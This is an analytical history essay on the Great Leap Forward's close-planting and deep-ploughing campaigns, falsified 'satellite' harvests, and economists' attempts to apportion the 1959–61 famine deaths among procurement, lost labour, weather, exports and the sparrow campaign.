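Mao summed up good farming in eight Chinese characters, which stood for soil improvement, fertilizer, water, seed, close planting, plant protection, field management and tools. According to *Eight-Point Charter of Agriculture (1958)*, he condensed them from twelve measures that the government had adopted in January 1956. In *Red Revolution, Green Revolution*, Schmalzer (2016) points out that the format resembled "eight-character fortune-telling", a village custom of predicting people's lives from the date and hour of their birth. Mao had criticized the custom in 1927, but the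 eight-character format made the programme easy to remember.

Most of the eight points would raise yields if applied in moderation. Chinese fields were short of nitrogen, so more manure helped, and irrigation protected crops in dry springs. Better seed and pest control also worked. Planting slightly closer together often helps, especially on well-fertilized land, because widely spaced plants let sunlight fall on bare ground. Ploughing slightly deeper can break up a hard layer of soil that blocks roots.

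None of the eight characters included a number, so "close" planting could mean a fifth more plants or eight times as many. The twelve measures of 1956 had included intensive cultivation but had not named close planting, so the shorter list gave close planting much more prominence.

An earlier attempt to improve farm tools had already failed. In *The Mao Era in Objects*, Matten describes a Soviet-style plough with two wheels and two blades, which suited light soils but not China's small terraced plots. Mao wanted six million within three to five years. Factories made 1.7 million in 1956, and many ended up on farmhouse walls. Zhou Enlai and Liu Shaoqi, two of the more cautious leaders, opposed the plan. In early 1958 Mao started a campaign to restore the plough's reputation.

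### Pressure for a quick method

Farms had to meet yield targets that plant breeding could not have achieved in time. The national programme, in a version printed in Mao's *Selected Works*, aimed within twelve years for average grain yields of 400 jin per mu (3,000 kilograms per hectare) north of the Yellow River, 500 (3,750) between the Yellow River and the Huai, and 800 (6,000) further south.

Local officials set targets above the national ones. Li Xuefeng (2007), in *淮陽縣「大躍進」運動研究* ("A Study of the Great Leap Forward in Huaiyang County"), reports that Huaiyang, in Henan province, harvested 290 jin per mu in 1957. That December its Party committee set targets of 400 for 1958, 600 for 1962 and 800 for 1967. The national target for the area north of the Huai, where the county lies, was 500. The committee also told its members to keep fighting "right-conservative thinking", which in practice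 could include doubting the targets.

In the spring of 1957, Henan's Party secretary, Pan Fusheng, backed a plan to reward farmers for producing more. Xu Ming's *吳芝圃與河南大躍進運動* ("Wu Zhipu and the Great Leap Forward in Henan", 1998) describes how the governor, Wu Zhipu, denounced the plan that August as a programme for developing capitalism, and then took control of the province.

A county that had to raise its yield by 38% in a year could not wait for new wheat varieties or a fertilizer factory, but it could start close planting and deep ploughing within weeks because they needed only seed and labour.

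### How much came from Lysenko

Popular accounts give Lysenko most of the blame. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of *Hungry Ghosts*, the journalist Jasper Becker's 1996 book on the famine, Mao expected that following Lysenko's dictates would raise yields dramatically. Fourie writes in *What was the Great Leap Forward?* that Mao imported pseudo-scientists from the Soviet Union.

There is good evidence that Lysenko's ideas had some influence. *Michurinist Biology in the People's Republic of China, 1948-1956* (Schneider 2012) describes a campaign by the Ministry of Agriculture that made Lysenko's biology widely known and accepted. Becker quotes Mao saying that plants grow easily in company and are comfortable together, which is very close to Lysenko's view. On 4 March 1958, as the Leap was beginning, *People's Daily* printed an article by Lysenko on the achievements of his agrobiology.

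Lysenko's school lost its monopoly in China in 1956, and Mao launched the Great Leap Forward partly out of dissatisfaction with the slow Soviet path. According to Schmalzer, the Party increasingly praised *tu* knowledge (native, rustic, from the masses) over *yang* knowledge (foreign, professional), and Soviet experts counted as *yang*. This attitude was older than Chinese Lysenkoism. Luo Tianyu (Le Tianyu in Schmalzer's spelling), the official who ran the ministry's campaign, had made his name in the Communists' wartime base by producing sugar from local beets with handmade equipment. In 1942 he attacked the use of foreign textbooks there and sent biology students to learn from peasants. When Michurinist biology reached China in 1948, he already had his own reasons to like a doctrine that favoured practical farmers over laboratory scientists.

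Close planting and deep ploughing also had Chinese precedents. Mencius had recommended deep ploughing in the fourth century BC. In the early 1950s officials publicized Chen Yongkang, a Jiangsu farmer with exceptional rice yields who set small clumps of seedlings close together. In May 1958 Mao praised a report from Changge county, Henan, on turning over its fields to a depth of about 50 centimetres. He asked why other counties could not do the same within three years.

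Students For Liberty (2017) traces deep ploughing to the Soviet farmer Terentiy Maltsev, whom the group calls a colleague of Lysenko. The link to Maltsev is doubtful, at least for the method China used. He loosened the soil to around 40 or 50 centimetres once every few years without turning it over, and tilled only the surface in between. Copying the depth but turning the soil over would omit the part of his method that kept the fertile layer on top.

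Judith Shapiro, in *Mao's War Against Nature* (2001), puts more weight on the urgency of the campaign and the habit of imposing one model everywhere. Her explanation seems more accurate than one that treats the practices as a simple import from Moscow. Lysenko's theory gave officials a reason to think that density had no upper limit, but Chinese leaders chose how densely to plant and how deeply to plough, and competition between counties drove both to greater extremes.

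### What crowding does to a grain field

Becker reports that farmers in southern China customarily planted about 1.5 million rice seedlings per hectare, but that officials ordered 6 to 7.5 million in 1958 and 12 to 15 million in 1959. At 15 million, each seedling had a square of ground less than 3 centimetres across, compared with about 8 centimetres at the customary density.

The effect on yield depends on the crop, soil and fertilizer, but a simple curve shows the general shape. Let d be the density, with d = 1 at the customary rate, and set the customary yield at 1. Then suppose that

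yield = 4d / (1 + d)²

The formula multiplies two effects. Total plant growth rises with density but levels off, because the field gets only so much light, water and nitrogen. The Japanese botanists Shinozaki and Kira had published this relationship in 1956, and 2d/(1 + d) is one version of it. Crowded plants also put less of their growth into grain, because they grow tall, thin stems to reach the light and many never form a proper ear. The factor 2/(1 + d) represents this decline. At four times the customary density, total growth is 1.6 times normal but the share that becomes grain is 0.4 of normal, so the yield is 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 of normal.

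A planner who denies that plants compete expects each one to produce as much as before, so he predicts a yield of 4 at d = 4 and 8 at d = 8. He also needs more seed to plant at these densities. The table below assumes a wheat field that normally yields 1,000 kilograms per hectare from 120 kilograms of seed.

| Density (customary = 1) | Seed sown (kg/ha) | Harvest on the curve (kg/ha) | Left after replacing the seed (kg/ha) | Harvest predicted without competition (kg/ha) |
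|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 1,000 | 880 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 240 | 889 | 649 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 480 | 640 | 160 | 4,000 |
| 8 | 960 | 395 | −565 | 8,000 |

When the farm sows at eight times the usual density, it harvests less than half as much grain as it sowed. A moderate crop failure is enough to cause this, because most of the loss is edible grain used as seed.

The curve is an illustration. Real wheat and rice yields vary less near the middle than it shows, changing little over a fairly wide range of densities, because a plant with room around it grows extra stems. Very dense fields can yield less than the curve shows, because thin stems fall over in wind and rain, and fungi spread quickly between damp leaves.

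The curve also helps explain how honest people could believe in close planting. Suppose a village had always planted at half the best density. Doubling it would raise the yield by 12.5%, a gain that the village could truthfully report and that would give officials good reason to call for another doubling. The second doubling would erase the gain, and a third would leave the yield 28% below where it started.

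### Turning the soil upside down

Chinese farmers usually ploughed 10 to 20 centimetres deep. On 29 August 1958 the Party's Central Committee called for ploughing ordinary land to at least one Chinese foot, about 33 centimetres, and high-yield plots to at least two, and for finishing all suitable land within two or three years. Students For Liberty gives a depth of one to two metres. Some villages probably did dig trenches that deep, but this was well beyond the national standard. Fourie writes that farmers planted seeds up to two metres deep, which must be a misunderstanding, since no wheat or rice seedling could reach the surface from there.

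Advocates argued that deeper loose soil would let roots grow longer and support a heavier crop. This works where a compacted layer blocks the roots and the soil underneath is decent. But most of a field's organic matter and nitrogen is in the topsoil, which farmers have often manured for centuries. If the top 15 centimetres contain 1.5% organic matter and the soil below contains 0.5%, mixing everything to 50 centimetres leaves only 0.8% throughout. If workers instead turn the soil upside down, young plants start in the 0.5% layer, and their roots may never reach the richer soil. Rebuilding the surface can take years of manuring.

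In rice paddies, farmers puddle the same field every year to create a dense layer under the mud and hold the water in. Digging through this layer can drain the field and leave mud too deep for a buffalo to walk in.

Few ploughs could reach half a metre, so people did much of the digging with shovels and hoes. Digging a hectare to 50 centimetres means turning over 5,000 cubic metres of earth. If one person can turn over 10 cubic metres a day, the hectare takes 500 working days, where a farmer with an ox might have ploughed it in less than a week. Changge's plan covered about 75,000 hectares, based on the county's own figure of 1.12 million mu. At that rate, digging it by hand would have taken 200,000 people roughly six months, much of which they needed for harvesting, sowing and collecting manure.

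### Satellites

In June 1958 *People's Daily* reported that a farm in Suiping county, Henan, had harvested 2,105 jin of wheat per mu, or nearly 16 tonnes per hectare. Other counties soon reported higher yields. People called such records "satellites", after the Soviet Sputnik of the previous year. That summer, villagers in Pi county, Jiangsu, painted a mural called *Wheatie Weighs In at over Ten Thousand Jin*. In September, Huanjiang county in Guangxi announced a rice yield of 130,434 jin per mu.

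The claimed yield equals 978 tonnes per hectare, or about 98 kilograms of grain per square metre. Spread loosely over the whole plot, the grain would have been about 17 centimetres deep. Anyone who had threshed rice could tell that no field produces that much.

Officials produced these yields mainly by having villagers dig up nearly ripe rice from many fields and pack it into one shortly before visitors came to watch the harvest. Mao's doctor, Li Zhisui, wrote in his memoirs that he had heard officials in Hubei did this in the fields along Mao's railway route and set up electric fans to keep the packed plants from rotting. Later accounts of the Huanjiang record describe rice from more than 100 mu going into a plot of about one. At 400 jin per mu, 100 mu would hold 40,000 jin, which is too little to explain the record, so somebody must also have cheated when weighing the harvest.

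The rice in a satellite plot had grown at ordinary spacing in other fields before it was moved there, so the plot was not evidence that rice can grow that densely. It looked convincing because visitors could see a dense field full of grain. Moving the plants probably also destroyed some of the grain through damage and rot.

Lu Huilin, in *“卫星”是如何上天的* ("How the 'Satellites' Went Up"), asks why village officials went along with this. He describes them as being at the bottom of a hierarchy in which every level put pressure on the one below, and says they then added to the pressure themselves. He also thinks that many peasants, after the state had repeatedly taken their property, had become too indifferent to object to what happened to a harvest that was no longer theirs.

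### Scientists after the Anti-Rightist Campaign

In 1957, ten months after its promise to scientists at Qingdao, the Party began the Anti-Rightist Campaign. It labelled more than half a million people "rightists", many of them educated people who had criticized it at its own invitation. People given this label could lose their jobs or be sent to labour camps. Agronomists who read about the Huanjiang rice in 1958 had seen this happen to colleagues the year before.

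Doubts about farming were dangerous even when they were purely technical. *China's Great Leap Famine* (Schmalzer, 2019) shows that officials treated practical problems as problems with people's thinking. In August 1957 *People's Daily* described a county in Shanxi where 90% of farm members had complained of a grain shortage. After "education and discussion", only 10% still said they lacked grain. The newspaper presented this as a success, though nothing in the account suggests that anyone had brought more grain or checked how much people had. During the Leap, Schmalzer writes, people who doubted that the masses could work miracles risked being called rightists or counter-revolutionaries, sometimes with deadly results.

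The best-known scientific endorsement came from Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer who had worked at the California Institute of Technology. In June 1958 he wrote in *China Youth Daily* that sunlight set the final limit on yields. He argued that if plants could use 30% of the sunlight that reached a field in a year, and a fifth of what they made was edible, the field could produce more than twenty times the 2,000 jin per mu in the latest reports, or over 40,000 jin per mu (300 tonnes per hectare).

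Starting the calculation from sunlight was sound, but the 30% capture rate was far too high, an error a plant physiologist could easily have corrected. A good crop captures around 1% over a year, which gives a yield of about 10 tonnes per hectare in the same calculation. That is a good harvest, though ordinary by modern standards.

Some biologists joined the competition to promise high yields. Xue Pangao, who worked for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, later described how its biology division pledged in July 1958 to grow 60,000 jin of wheat per mu on experimental plots. By his account, the best plot produced about 900 jin, which was an excellent crop for the time but only 1.5% of the pledge.

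Other scientists studied close planting without attacking the policy. In 1959 the plant physiologist Yin Hongzhang and his colleagues in Shanghai published measurements of how light fades on its way down through rice fields, which a planner would need to choose a density. They presented the work as research in support of close planting, which was probably safer than saying that the orders were wrong. The measurements would have been of little use to a county official who needed a simple number for the next week's planting.

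### Experiments that worked

Some historians object to treating the whole period as fraud and fantasy. Ho and Schmalzer (2026), in *A Revolution Across Art and Science*, accept that the Leap was a catastrophe but argue that people also took part in real experiments, in fields from weather forecasting to biogas. In 1958 the journal *Insect World* used political language to praise peasants in Guangxi for making an insecticide from local plants, but that language does not mean the insecticide failed.

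Schmalzer traces the Leap's field trials to a respectable Chinese tradition of testing policies in one place before spreading them, which derived partly from American-style farm extension projects in China before the revolution. During the Leap, *People's Daily* promoted "three-in-one" groups, in which a Party official, a technician and experienced peasants ran trial fields together. By 1960 a single county in Jilin reported 645 of them. Officials had good reason to inflate this number, and it does not show how many groups compared two plots fairly. But the design was good, because experienced peasants knew the land and a technician could keep records.

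The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, whom Schmalzer cites, argues that during the Leap officials still used the language of local experiment but increasingly imposed national models, whether or not these suited the place. Schmalzer agrees, though she finds more genuine experiment than he does. She adds that radical slogans about self-reliance could help a village resist a bad model imposed from above.

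Matten's examples from tool-making are the most convincing. A national exhibition in 1958 led to a catalogue of local inventions, with building instructions, materials and costs. One booklet described how Suqian county in Jiangsu fitted wheelbarrows with ball bearings and raised their load from 200 to 600 jin. Where steel was scarce, people made the balls from glass, porcelain or even acorns. The booklet was propaganda, and the threefold gain may be exaggerated. Still, anyone pushing a barrow could tell within minutes whether the bearings helped, and could remove them if they didn't.

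The failure of close planting took weeks to show. The seedlings looked good at first because a dense field is greener than a sparse one. By the time they turned yellow and fell over, the seed had been used up and it was often too late in the season to replant. The person who had chosen the density usually worked in an office some distance from the field.

### Mao's letter of April 1959

On 29 April 1959 Mao wrote directly to officials at every level from the province down to the production team, the small group that worked a set of fields. In *Intra Party Correspondence* he rejected the claim that closer planting was always better. He blamed the claim on inexperienced young officials and some higher-level organizations, and noted that older and middle-aged people doubted it. He wanted the young, middle-aged and old to meet and agree on a density. He called rigid orders from above "not only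 useless, but also very harmful". Provinces could offer a figure for reference only, and he called for research to find better ones for each climate, soil and crop.

Mao said a team that had harvested 300 jin per mu would do very well to add 100 or 200. He called promises of 800 or 1,000 "mere bragging" and said teams should ignore such targets if they came from above. He told people to report exactly what they harvested, and admitted that pressure from higher levels had caused many of the false reports.

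The letter also dealt with the policy of sowing much less land and leaving the rest unplanted. This policy had grown out of the supposed record harvests, since farms would need less land if a mu could really produce thousands of jin. Mao still liked the idea but now thought it would take more than ten years to carry out in full. For the next three years he wanted farms to sow widely.

Most of the letter's agronomic advice was sound, and much of it resembled what Soviet specialists had said about vernalization in 1929. But it came after farms had sown the winter wheat the previous autumn, and when those in the south were already transplanting rice. Mao also left out his own part in the pressure, including his question about why other counties could not match Changge. Local officials had to guess whether the letter or the previous year's campaign better reflected what he wanted. In Sichuan,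 the Party secretary, Li Jingquan, reportedly kept the letter from many villages and went on demanding dense planting. If Becker's figures for 1959 are right, some southern officials doubled planting densities in the year Mao told them to stop giving such orders.

For a few weeks in mid-1959, it seemed that officials might be rewarded for honest reporting. In notes dated 29 June and 2 July, Mao proposed a book for local officials about people who had refused to follow prevailing opinion or make false reports in 1958. On 14 July the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter criticizing the exaggeration of the previous year. Mao circulated the letter to the Party leaders meeting at Lushan, had Peng dismissed, and began a new campaign against "right opportunists".

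## How far bad agronomy caused the deaths of the Great Chinese Famine

Famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people in China from 1959 to 1961, mostly in grain-growing villages. Close planting and deep ploughing wasted seed and labour, but nobody has measured how much they reduced the harvest. They probably did more damage by making impossible harvest figures believable. Officials who thought a field could yield several times its usual harvest took more grain from the villages and had them sow less land. Both changes appear in the official statistics.

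### Counting the dead

Demographers estimate famine deaths by comparing deaths in the famine years with the number expected in normal years. The official death rate rose from 10.8 per 1,000 people in 1957 to 25.4 in 1960. Bernstein (1984), in *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants*, applied the official rates to a population of 650 million and got about 15 million deaths above the 1957 level.

That total depends heavily on the 1957 death rate, which the demographer John Aird thought suspiciously low for a developing country. If the normal rate was one death per 1,000 people higher, the total for 1958 to 1961 falls by 2.6 million. But officials who failed to register deaths in 1957 presumably missed some in 1960 too. If they missed a third of all deaths every year, the total rises to 22.5 million.

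Infant deaths make the death toll still more uncertain. A survey in 1982 showed that families had widely under-reported them, and demographers also have to guess how many babies would have been born, and died, without the famine. The conventional estimate is about 30 million deaths. Bramall's *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962* lists later estimates of 32.5 million by Cao Shuji, 36 million by Yang Jisheng and over 45 million by Frank Dikötter. Bramall doubts Dikötter's figure because it repeats a claim by Chen Yizi, who collected his data for a team with orders to discredit Mao's government. Dikötter trusts the archives because he thinks officials gained nothing by declaring extra deaths, but Bramall replies that they could exaggerate deaths to get a lower grain quota.

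The timing of the deaths is less disputed. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) estimates up to a million excess deaths in 1958, about 4 million in 1959, 10 million in 1960 and 2 million in 1961. Bad agronomy can explain few of the 1958 deaths, because farms had planted much of that year's grain before the most extreme orders arrived, and the country harvested more per person than in 1957.

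### From a false harvest to an empty store

In 1958 the government forecast a harvest of 525 million tonnes, 2.7 times the previous year's. That November Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, told Mao that, allowing for exaggeration, the harvest was about 425 million tonnes, and at worst 375 million. The government announced the lower figure, then cut it to 250 million in August 1959 and to 200 million in 1979. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) compared the 200 million figure with the labour, land and other inputs that farms used and concluded that it was still about 6% too high.

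The leaders knew that the harvest reports were inflated and discounted them, but by far too little. According to Fan and colleagues, Shandong province reported about four times its true harvest and Sichuan twice, while Jilin exaggerated by only 13%, so no single discount could have corrected them all. Xue Muqiao, the head of the national statistics bureau, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the genuine figures in case the central government asked for them later.

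The table shows the later official figures, as An and colleagues compiled them. The export figures come from Fan and colleagues and from Bramall, and the 1957 figure is the average for 1953–57. Yields are output divided by sown area.

| Year | Output (million tonnes) | Grain area sown (million hectares) | Yield (kg/ha) | Procurement (million tonnes) | Net exports (million tonnes) | Grain left per villager (kg) |
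|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 195 | 134 | 1,460 | 46 | 2.1 | 273 |
| 1958 | 200 | 128 | 1,560 | 52 | 2.7 | 268 |
| 1959 | 170 | 116 | 1,470 | 64 | 4.2 | 193 |
| 1960 | 143 | 122 | 1,170 | 47 | 2.7 | 182 |
| 1961 | 148 | 121 | 1,220 | 37 | −4.5 | 209 |

The last column includes seed and animal feed, which people did not eat, and leaves out grain that the state took and later sold back to villages, but it is still a reasonable guide to the change. Between 1957 and 1959, the grain left per villager fell by 80 kilograms, about 46 because of the smaller harvest and about 33 because of higher procurement.

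The false harvest figures made the higher procurement look harmless. In 1959 the state took 64 million tonnes of grain, or 38% of the real harvest. The same amount would have been 17% of the 375 million tonnes first claimed for 1958, a lower rate than in 1957, and would have left each villager about 570 kilograms. Even a harvest of 250 million tonnes, the corrected figure for 1958, would have left each villager about 340 kilograms. An official who trusted the corrected figure and expected a similar harvest in 1959 could therefore raise procurement by 39% over its 1957 level and still think that villagers were eating better than before.

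Becker gives an example from Guangshan county, Henan, which An and colleagues quote. Officials there reported a harvest of 239,280 tonnes when the real one was 88,392. They set the levy at 75,500 tonnes, which was 32% of the reported harvest and 85% of the real one. When they had collected only 62,500 tonnes, they launched a brutal campaign to find the grain that peasants were supposedly hiding.

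The false figures also led to the policy of sowing less land. By late 1958 leaders were worrying about where to store all the grain, and in 1959 Liu Shaoqi, the new head of state, imagined planting only a third of the arable land with grain, with another third under trees and other crops and the rest fallow. The government never fully carried this out, but the grain area fell by 18 million hectares, or 13%, between 1957 and 1959. At the 1957 yield, that land would have produced 26 million tonnes, about as much as the whole fall in output.

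The average yield per hectare was almost the same in 1959 as in 1957. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that close planting and deep ploughing ruined the national crop in their first full year, because farms may have abandoned their worst land first, which would raise the average and hide losses elsewhere. Yields fell by a fifth in 1960, but by then many farmers were starving and the weather was worse.

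The loss of workers also reduced the harvest. The farm workforce fell by 38 million between 1957 and 1958 as people left to build factories and dams or to smelt iron in backyard furnaces. Some grain rotted unharvested. A former commune official in Henan later described 1958 to one of the economists as "a year of bumper crops without a bumper harvest".

### Why the quotas stayed high after Lushan

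The Lushan meeting in the summer of 1959 was the best chance to lower the quotas before the autumn harvest. Peng Dehuai lost his post there over a letter about exaggeration, which, as Fan and colleagues point out, did not mention famine. On 22 August, shortly after the meeting ended, the government cut its figure for the 1958 harvest by a third, conceding much of what Peng had said. But local officials had seen what happened to him and kept reporting high yields, and procurement rose to its highest level of the decade.

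Xinyang, the prefecture that includes Guangshan, was among the areas worst affected by the famine. At least a million people died there between October 1959 and April 1960. Local leaders hid the famine and stopped refugees from leaving, and Mao heard about it only in October 1960.

Economists disagree about why procurement did not fall with the harvest. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared argued in 2015 that the procurement system was too rigid. They started from the odd fact that rural death rates were higher in places that grew more grain per person. They argued that the countryside kept enough food on average to avoid a severe famine, so the way the shortage was distributed had to explain the deaths.

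Suppose two villages each need 70 tonnes of grain. Planners expect the first to harvest 100 tonnes and the second 80, so they set quotas of 30 and 10. If both harvests come in 20% short, the first village grows 80 tonnes and keeps 50, while the second grows 64 and keeps 54. The first village grows more grain but goes hungrier, because the quotas take each village's entire expected surplus and its harvest falls short by more tonnes. Meng and her co-authors concluded that setting quotas from expected harvests was an important contributor to the deaths.

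Fan and colleagues accept that the procurement system was inefficient but think it could adjust when the central government knew about a bad harvest. After floods in 1954, the state cut procurement in Hubei province from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent in grain. In most years from 1954 to 1962, procurement fell in provinces where output fell, but this pattern disappeared in 1959 and 1960, when it would have saved the most people.

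Fan and colleagues then used provincial data for 1954 to 1966 to compare how much grain the central government moved out of each province with how much procured grain provincial officials sold back to villages. In 1959 provincial officials were already selling more back in provinces with worse famine, but the central government did not start favouring those provinces in its grain transfers until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine and that leaders in Beijing largely did not.

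These data can't fully separate ignorance from indifference, since a government that knew about the famine but cared more about cities and exports would have moved the same grain. The cut in sowing is better evidence of ignorance, because even a ruthless government would want more grain planted if it knew grain was running out. But a few reports of shortages reached Beijing in 1959. The central government told local officials to solve the problem and, some months later, accepted their assurances that they had. Mao himself admitted in a letter of April 1959 that many harvest reports were false. He was blunter in a 1962 speech quoted by Bernstein, saying that "there was not enough grain but we insisted that there was". The leaders seem to have been badly misinformed about the size of the famine, but they had also punished the people most likely to correct them.

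Career incentives made the pressure uneven across provinces. James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011) compared provinces led by full members of the Party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members, who had an obvious next promotion to work for. The alternates' provinces had an excess procurement ratio about 3% higher. Kung and Chen calculate that political rank explains 16.83% of the excess death rate, an effect that worked through procurement.

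The state fed the cities with the grain it procured and exported some of it. City workers had a guaranteed monthly grain ration, which in 1956 ranged from 14 kilograms for office staff to 25 for the heaviest manual jobs, while villagers had whatever was left after procurement. Lin and Yang (1998) argued that economists should study the causes of the output collapse and of the famine separately, since a country can lose part of its harvest without mass starvation if it shares out the rest. In a later study of provincial death rates, they found that both the smaller harvest and this bias toward cities increased mortality. Yang (2008), in *China's Agricultural Crisis and Famine of 1959–1961*, reached much the same conclusion after surveying the literature.

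Kasahara and Li (2017) estimated the effect of exports by comparing counties that specialized in different crops, since a rise in exports of one crop hit some counties harder than others. They attribute 12% of the excess deaths in 1960 to exports, although net exports were only about 2% of the harvest in 1959 and 1960. A cause's share of the deaths can be much larger than its share of the grain because losing a little more grain kills many people who are already close to starvation. State granaries still held 16.5 million tonnes in 1960.

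### What reduced the harvest

An and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to divide up the fall in output. They began with a model in which food works like an investment. A farm worker's strength in year t is

h(t) = δ × h(t−1) + c(t)

where c is the food the worker eats and δ is the fraction of last year's strength that remains. Stronger workers grow more grain, and whatever the state leaves them after one harvest feeds them until the next. Taking too much grain this year therefore reduces next year's harvest as well.

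Economists simulated planners who believe that collective farms have raised productivity by 40% when it has fallen by 5%. The planners move workers into industry and take more grain, the remaining workers weaken, and output collapses for two years before it recovers. The economists got a similar collapse without the false belief by making the planners more impatient for industrial output, and the damage was greatest when the planners were both mistaken and impatient. We therefore can't tell from the path of output alone whether the real planners were mistaken or only impatient.

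An and colleagues fitted a statistical model of grain production to provincial data for 1954 to 1977, with 17 provinces in the full version. They found that leaving villagers 10% less grain reduced the following harvest by about 4%. At that rate, the fall in grain left to villagers, from 273 to 193 kilograms per person, would cut the next harvest by about 13%. They divided the fall in output from 1957 to 1960 among its causes as follows.

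| Cause | Share of the fall in output |
|---|---|
| Weaker workers, after excessive procurement | 51.7% |
| Labour, land and animals diverted from grain | 28.6% |
| Communal dining and other radical programmes | 17.5% |
| Bad weather | 16.2% |
| More fertilizer and irrigation, which offset some losses | −15.8% |

These percentages are less certain than they look. Procurement and diversion together account for about 80% here, but Li and Yang, two of the same economists, put them at 61% in the version of *The Great Leap Forward* published in 2005. Since the estimate changed by about 20 points when they revised their work, the decimal places mean very little. The ranking of causes also depends on how far back one traces them, because false harvest reports were part of the reason procurement was excessive.

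The reduction in sown land accounts for only 7.7% of the fall in output in the 2001 breakdown, although simple division suggests that it could explain the whole fall in 1959. The figures differ partly because the breakdown runs to 1960, when farms had replanted some of the land. In the model, farms that lose a tenth of their land also lose less than a tenth of their output, because they can work the remaining fields more carefully. This assumption is usually sensible, but it is less suitable when the state is also taking workers away.

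The loss of farm animals had started before the Leap. Shuo Chen and Xiaohuan Lan, whose research Fourie describes, found that peasants killed almost 10 million draught animals during the collectivization of 1955 to 1957 because they preferred the meat and hides to a low payment that might never arrive. An and colleagues estimate that the decline in animals and machinery together caused 2.6% of the fall in output.

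China's government long blamed the weather, and the official verdict in Mao's time was that the famine was seven-tenths natural and three-tenths man-made. Y. Y. Kueh, who made the most detailed study of weather data, found that weather explained barely 20% of the output lost in 1960 and 1961, and that the cut in sown area mattered most. His provincial averages may hide some damage. Bramall notes that in Sichuan, floods in the west and drought in the east averaged out to apparently normal rainfall. But after checking records from more than 20 local weather stations there, he too concluded that weather played a minor role. An and colleagues' figure of 16.2% relies on a 1999 survey that asked local experts to rate each year's weather since 1954. Some may have remembered the famine years as stormier or drier than they were, which would make the figure too high.

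The effect of communal dining is harder to judge. By the autumn of 1958 communes had opened more than 2.65 million kitchens, where people could at first eat as much as they liked. Some economists think this used up grain that villages needed the following spring. Bramall is sceptical, because officials brought in rationing before starvation appeared and other statistical work gives the theory little support. The 17.5% in the table does not isolate the effect of communal dining, because An and colleagues used a province's participation in it as a stand-in for radical policies in general.

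### Two billion sparrows

The best estimate of deaths from a false belief about farming is for the campaign against sparrows. In 1955, after farmers complained that sparrows ate their grain, Mao put the birds on a list of four pests to exterminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. Zhu Xi, a biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, objected that sparrows also eat insects. He cited Frederick the Great of Prussia, who tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to bring the birds back from abroad. Insects make up as much as 70–80% of what young sparrows eat.

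The large-scale killing of sparrows began in 1958. People smashed nests and eggs, shot at birds with slingshots, and banged pots to keep sparrows from landing until they died of exhaustion. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years. In November 1959, after insects had spread widely, the academy's Party secretary sent Mao a report with data on what sparrows ate. Mao called off the campaign in March 1960 and replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests.

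Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, estimated the damage from killing sparrows by comparing counties. Nobody had counted the sparrows beforehand, so they used ecological models to score how well each county suited the birds. Before 1958, the score was unrelated to farm output. Afterwards, each increase of one standard deviation went with a 5.3% larger fall in rice yields and an 8.7% larger fall in wheat yields. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground where locusts and planthoppers do less damage, did better in counties that suited sparrows, probably because farmers switched to them. That pattern fits insect damage better than a general collapse of farming.

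The state also raised procurement in these counties. Frank and colleagues think the government sincerely expected more grain once the sparrows were gone. They estimate that the campaign caused 19.6% of the national fall in crop yields and nearly two million deaths. Two million is between 4% and 12% of the famine's deaths, depending on the estimate of the total.

The comparison between counties is much stronger evidence than the national totals. It shows how much worse counties well suited to sparrows did than counties poorly suited to them, so calculating a national total from it requires an assumption about losses in the counties with the fewest sparrows. The comparison could also mislead if officials in the well-suited counties pushed other harmful policies harder. Frank and colleagues control for procurement, steel production, livestock and machinery, among other things, but the controls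 they list do not include how densely farms planted their crops.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies isolates the effect of close planting or deep ploughing. Bramall lists close planting among the changes that reduced output, along with growing two rice crops a year in unsuitable places and planting wheat on land that farmers had used to store water in winter. But he gives no figure for the effect of close planting. An and colleagues have no variable for close planting or deep ploughing. If provinces that pushed communal dining also pushed close planting, the 17.5% probably includes some of the loss from close planting. If every province planted too closely in the same years, the loss could easily be counted in the model under hunger or steelmaking, which also rose in those years.

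Comparing the most radical provinces with the rest does not separate the harm done by agronomy from the harm done by procurement. Sichuan, where Li Jingquan reportedly kept up dense planting, had more famine deaths than any other province. But net procurement there also reached 38% of the harvest in 1959, by Bramall's figures, and the death rate had already doubled in 1958. Li was responsible for both policies, so the provincial death toll doesn't show which did more harm. Bramall found that death rates varied almost at random between Sichuan's counties, and he infers that much depended on how local officials responded to orders.

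A rough calculation suggests how much grain dense planting could have lost. Suppose farms planted a tenth of the 1959 grain area, or 11.6 million hectares, at twice the customary density, and this cut the yield by 11%. The country would have lost about 2 million tonnes of grain. At four times the customary density, with a 36% cut in yield, the loss would have been about 6 million tonnes. The extra seed could have used up to 4 million tonnes more if all of it was wheat. The larger yield loss and the extra seed together come to as much as 10 million tonnes, more than twice the net exports of 1959. Yet the yield loss would have lowered the national average by less than 4%, too little to detect in statistics this poor. The direct loss may therefore have been anywhere from small to large enough to kill a great many people.

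Records of planting density from enough counties might narrow this range. Researchers could compare densely planted counties with similar ones that had the same quotas, much as Frank and colleagues did with sparrows, to estimate how much of the lost output was due to dense planting. To estimate the share of deaths, they would also need to know how much grain each village had to spare.

Adding such a share to those in the other studies would also be wrong, because they measure different things, such as the fall in output between 1957 and 1960, deaths in 1960 alone, or excess death rates across provinces. The shares overlap too, since ambitious officials, grain exports and the killing of sparrows all did some of their harm through procurement.

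Even with perfect data, the shares of the deaths due to each cause would not have to add up to 100%. For example, a village that needs 70 tonnes of grain, grows 100 and delivers 20 has 10 tonnes to spare. If dense planting cuts the harvest to 90 and a false report raises the quota to 30, the village is left with 60 tonnes and people starve. Removing either cause would leave the village with the 70 tonnes it needs. Each cause therefore explains the whole shortage, and there is no correct way to split the deaths between them.

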